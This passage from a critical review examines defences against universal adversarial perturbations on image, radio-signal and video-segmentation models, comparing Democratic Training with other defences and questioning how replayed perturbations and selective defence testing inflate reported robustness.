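| LaVAN | 60.1 | 1.4 | 23.2 | 68.5 |
| GAP | 63.2 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 71.3 |
| SGA | 79.0 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 66.2 |

The defence worked about equally well against all four attacks, whereas the PRN and SFR had both done worse on attacks missing from their training. However, Sun and colleagues did not require the attacks to have a minimum strength, and some were weak even without the defence. Stochastic PGD reached its target on only 28.1% of images on undefended GoogLeNet, so a low success rate there after the repair is weaker evidence that the defence works.

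### Replayed and recomputed perturbations

Sun and colleagues obtained all these results by computing perturbations on the original networks, repairing the networks and then testing the same perturbations again. This is not explicit in the main text but is clear from an appendix, which describes a "secondary" attack that generates new perturbations on the repaired networks, with the same targets and settings as the "initial" attack. The next table compares the two tests, using DF-UAP. Figures are percentages, and the averages are calculated from the individual scores.

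| Network and data | Success rate: undefended | Success rate: replayed | Success rate: recomputed | Adversarial accuracy: replayed | Adversarial accuracy: recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 61.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1 | 7.7 | 28.8 | 43.1 | 34.4 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 54.9 | 49.1 |
| MobileNet, ASL Alphabet | 99.7 | 0.4 | 17.4 | 89.4 | 65.5 |
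| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2 | 1.8 | 40.9 | 71.5 | 38.5 |
| ResNet50, EuroSAT | 78.4 | 4.8 | 36.9 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Average of the six | 77.0 | 2.6 | 23.6 | 66.5 | 48.6 |

Recomputing the perturbations made the attack about nine times as successful. The repaired networks average about 79% accuracy on clean images, which the replayed perturbations lowered by 12 points and the recomputed ones by 30. Democratic Training still provides protection, since the attack reached its target on 77% of images without it. But on ShuffleNetV2 the recomputed perturbations sent four images in ten to the chosen class, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of the remaining success rate as "very low".

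The replayed scores are useful for the realistic case where an attacker computes a perturbation on the public version of a network and never sees the repaired one. This could happen because Sun and colleagues intend the defence for people who get a trained network from someone else. The recomputed scores apply if the attacker obtains the repaired network, but they are only lower limits on the possible damage. On the repaired ImageNet ResNet50, the researchers also recomputed perturbations with stochastic PGD and GAP, which had success rates of 16.5% and 1.1%. Stochastic PGD was stronger than DF-UAP on the repaired network, although it had been weaker on the original one. On the other five networks, they recomputed perturbations only with DF-UAP.

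Sun and colleagues also ran a test meant to represent an attacker who knows how the defence works. They changed DF-UAP's objective so that it also controls the entropy of the perturbed images, with a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 0.9 on this second aim. At $\rho=0.5$, perturbed images had an entropy of 7.07 on the original ResNet50, close to the 7.1 of clean images, and the attack's success rate was still 75.9%. A perturbation can therefore work without leaving the low-entropy signature. After the repair, the success rate was at most 0.1% for every value of $\rho$.

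The researchers conclude that even this attacker cannot get past the defence, but the perturbations were almost certainly replayed again. At $\rho=0$ the modified attack is DF-UAP. Its success rate should have been close to the recomputed attack's 11.5% if they had computed it on the repaired network, but it was 0.1%, close to the replay's 0.2%. This attacker knew about entropy but had no access to the repaired network, and no test gave an attacker both.

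### Larger and untargeted perturbations

Sun and colleagues also raised the norm bound from 10 to 15 on ResNet50, without repairing the network again for the larger size. The success rate was 11.5%, the same as for the recomputed perturbations at a bound of 10. Adversarial accuracy was lower, however, at 36.4% compared with 48.0%, so the success rate alone would not show that the larger perturbations did more harm.

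For untargeted perturbations, which only have to change the label, the researchers use the ordinary fooling ratio but still call it "attack success rate". The defence lowered it from 90.7% to 30.0% on average over six networks. They say the defence is less effective here than against targeted perturbations, where the success rate fell below 3%. That comparison is misleading, because any new label counts as a success in the untargeted test, while only the target label counts in the targeted test. Adversarial accuracy means the same in both, and on the same six networks it was 62.6% for untargeted perturbations and 66.5% for targeted ones. By this measure, the defence is only slightly worse against untargeted attacks, at least when the perturbations are replayed.

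The repaired networks lost an average of 3.4 points of clean accuracy in the untargeted test and 2.2 in the targeted one, so the two tests may have used different versions of the networks.

### Comparison with other defences

Sun and colleagues compared Democratic Training with several forms of adversarial training and four other defences. All figures in the table are averages in per cent, except the last column, which is in percentage points. The first two rows are calculated from the individual scores on six networks.

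| Defence | Success rate | Adversarial accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 12.1 | 0 |
| Democratic Training | 2.6 | 66.5 | −2.2 |
| Untargeted adversarial training | 45.5 | 29.5 | −16.8 |
| Targeted adversarial training | 16.7 | 46.4 | −10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 known perturbations | 22.3 | 47.6 | 0 |
| TRADES | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |
| SFR | 1.1 | 46.8 | −2.2 |
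| Clipping feature norms | 55.9 | 15.0 | −7.3 |
| Suppressing feature norms | 62.3 | 14.9 | −1.3 |
| DensePure | 1.0 | 80.2 | −12.1 |

Clipping and suppressing feature norms did little to stop targeted perturbations. Both methods limit the length of the activation vectors in a network's deeper layers. Universal patches, which are visible patterns confined to a small part of the image, tend to make these vectors very long, and the methods' developers introduced clipping in 2021 to stop them. The poor scores show that the methods work poorly against faint perturbations spread across the whole image, but they are weak evidence of how well the methods work against patches.

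Sun and colleagues call SFR's performance "comparable" to that of Democratic Training, and object mainly that SFR changes the network and needs precomputed perturbations. The two defences are comparable by success rate, but SFR's adversarial accuracy is about 20 points lower for the same loss of clean accuracy. SFR did much better in 2020, when it was tested on perturbations from the attack used in its training. Sun and colleagues tested it on DF-UAP but seem, from their description, to have trained it on the original universal attack, which could explain much of the drop.

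TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and DensePure seem to offer more robustness but lower clean accuracy. DensePure removes noise from an image several times with different random seeds, then combines the classifier's predictions by vote. However, the scores for both defences are hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The six networks have an average clean accuracy of about 81%, which should fall to about 70% with TRADES. Yet the adversarial accuracy with TRADES is 81.6%, and a perturbation is very unlikely to raise accuracy by 12 points. DensePure's scores have the same problem.

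One explanation is that these two averages cover other networks. Only the MobileNet and the CIFAR-10 network have clean accuracies high enough to remain at 81.6% after losing 11 points. On those two networks, Democratic Training had adversarial accuracies of 89.4% and 86.0% under replayed perturbations. TRADES and DensePure may therefore be no more robust than Democratic Training, but we would need scores for each network to tell.

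The adversarial training results also depend on how much training each method gets. For the first three methods, Sun and colleagues used the same small image set and the same number of attack steps as for Democratic Training. This compares efficiency fairly, but it doesn't show what longer training on more data could achieve. They also recomputed perturbations only for Democratic Training, so the comparison doesn't show which defence would hold up best against an attacker with full access.

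### A rejection system for radio signals

Outside image classification, *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) used recomputed perturbations as its main test. The classifier identifies which of 11 modulation schemes, or ways of encoding data, a radio signal uses. A jammer could transmit a universal perturbation over the signal to make a receiver misidentify the scheme.

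The defence passes the network's internal features to a support vector machine, which scores each scheme. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal. The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise classify correctly.

They adapted the original universal attack to this defence. At each step, the attack searches for the smallest additional perturbation that changes the label while keeping the highest score above the threshold, so that the input isn't rejected. The attack must therefore fool the classifier and avoid rejection at the same time. Akhtar and colleagues did not test their 2018 detector this way.

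The researchers repeated the attack ten times, each time with 50 randomly chosen signals, and tested every perturbation on 5,490 others. When the perturbation was as powerful as the background noise, the defended system's average accuracy was almost 20% higher than that of the undefended network, which was tested on perturbations computed against it. According to the researchers' formula, the ℓ2 norm of these perturbations was about 30% of the average signal's, compared with 4% for the usual image bounds.

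The researchers report the average effect of the ten perturbations, but not the effect of the most damaging one. Fifty signals per perturbation may also be too few for a strong attack. The researchers do not say whether a rejected signal counts as correct in the accuracy figures. This matters because a jammer who causes constant rejections has still disrupted the receiver.

### How attack papers test defences

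Many recent tests of defences appear in papers that propose new attacks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes both the network and the images while it builds the perturbation. Before each update of the perturbation, it adjusts the network's weights and then the images to increase the network's confidence in its original labels. Optimising the perturbation against these changes makes it stronger and helps it transfer to other networks.

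They tested the attack against JPEG compression and two defences that clean the image before classification. NRP uses a network trained to remove perturbations, while DiffPure adds random noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. The table gives average fooling ratios, in per cent, on five networks for the new attack and two earlier gradient attacks.

| Defence | SPGD | SGA | Dynamic maximin |
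|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| JPEG | 67.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| NRP | 49.4 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| DiffPure | 37.8 | 37.8 | 39.7 |

The new attack has the highest average in every row, but the table is less informative about the defences. With DiffPure, the fooling ratios are between 36% and 41% for every attack and network. Much of this fooling could come from DiffPure itself, because adding and removing noise can also change the label a network gives a clean image. The researchers don't report fooling ratios for clean images under each defence, so the share due to the attacks is unknown.

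They also don't say that they recomputed any perturbation with a defence in place. Other work shows how much this can matter for JPEG. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet50 protected by JPEG, using a version of the compression that lets gradients pass through. Accuracy fell to 0.24% at a bound of 8/255. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports accuracy close to zero for JPEG under adapted attacks, at a bound of 4/255. These attacks made a separate perturbation for each image, so they don't prove that a single universal perturbation could do the same. But they show that JPEG is a weak defence, so surviving it is not a demanding test for an attack.

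JPEG is also not representative of compression methods in general. Räber and colleagues found that methods that fill in realistic detail are harder to attack. One of them kept 21.2% accuracy, while JPEG kept 0.24% at the same perturbation bound. A paper that tested only that method would make compression look like a much better defence.

In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) attack systems that follow a marked object through a video. They add the same perturbation to every frame, changing each pixel value by at most 10, the usual limit. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the predicted region and its outline match the true ones. The attack lowered the score of one version of SAM2, a widely used segmentation model, from 89.0 to 12.1.

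The researchers then tried blurring the frames, skipping frames, setting the network's smallest weights to zero (pruning) and giving the model the correct outline again at regular intervals. They report that the attack remained effective against all four. The strongest blur was fairly mild, with a standard deviation of one pixel.

They also tested changes to the model's memory of earlier frames. Randomly deleting 75% of the removable memory entries raised the score under attack to only 18.2. The best result, 20.7, came from SAMURAI, an extension of SAM2 that uses motion to choose which frames to remember, and it recovered about 11% of the loss. But SAMURAI's developers designed it to track objects better, and pruning is normally a way to make networks smaller. These tests show that the attack still works after ordinary changes to the video or the model, but they don't show how well defences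 built to stop universal perturbations would work.

Neither attack paper includes the PRN, SFR, Democratic Training or an adversarially trained network. People who propose an attack want to show that it survives defences, so they have little reason to include one that stops it. A successful attack proves that the tested defence can fail, even if they chose that defence because it was weak, but it doesn't show how other defences would do.

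Comparisons by people with no attack of their own to promote can avoid this selection problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests a range of patch defences with both standard attacks and attacks adapted to each defence. It finds that the adapted attacks "substantially bypass existing defenses". Defences with complex or random components did relatively well, partly because those components make the patch hard to optimise, so a better optimisation method could remove that advantage.
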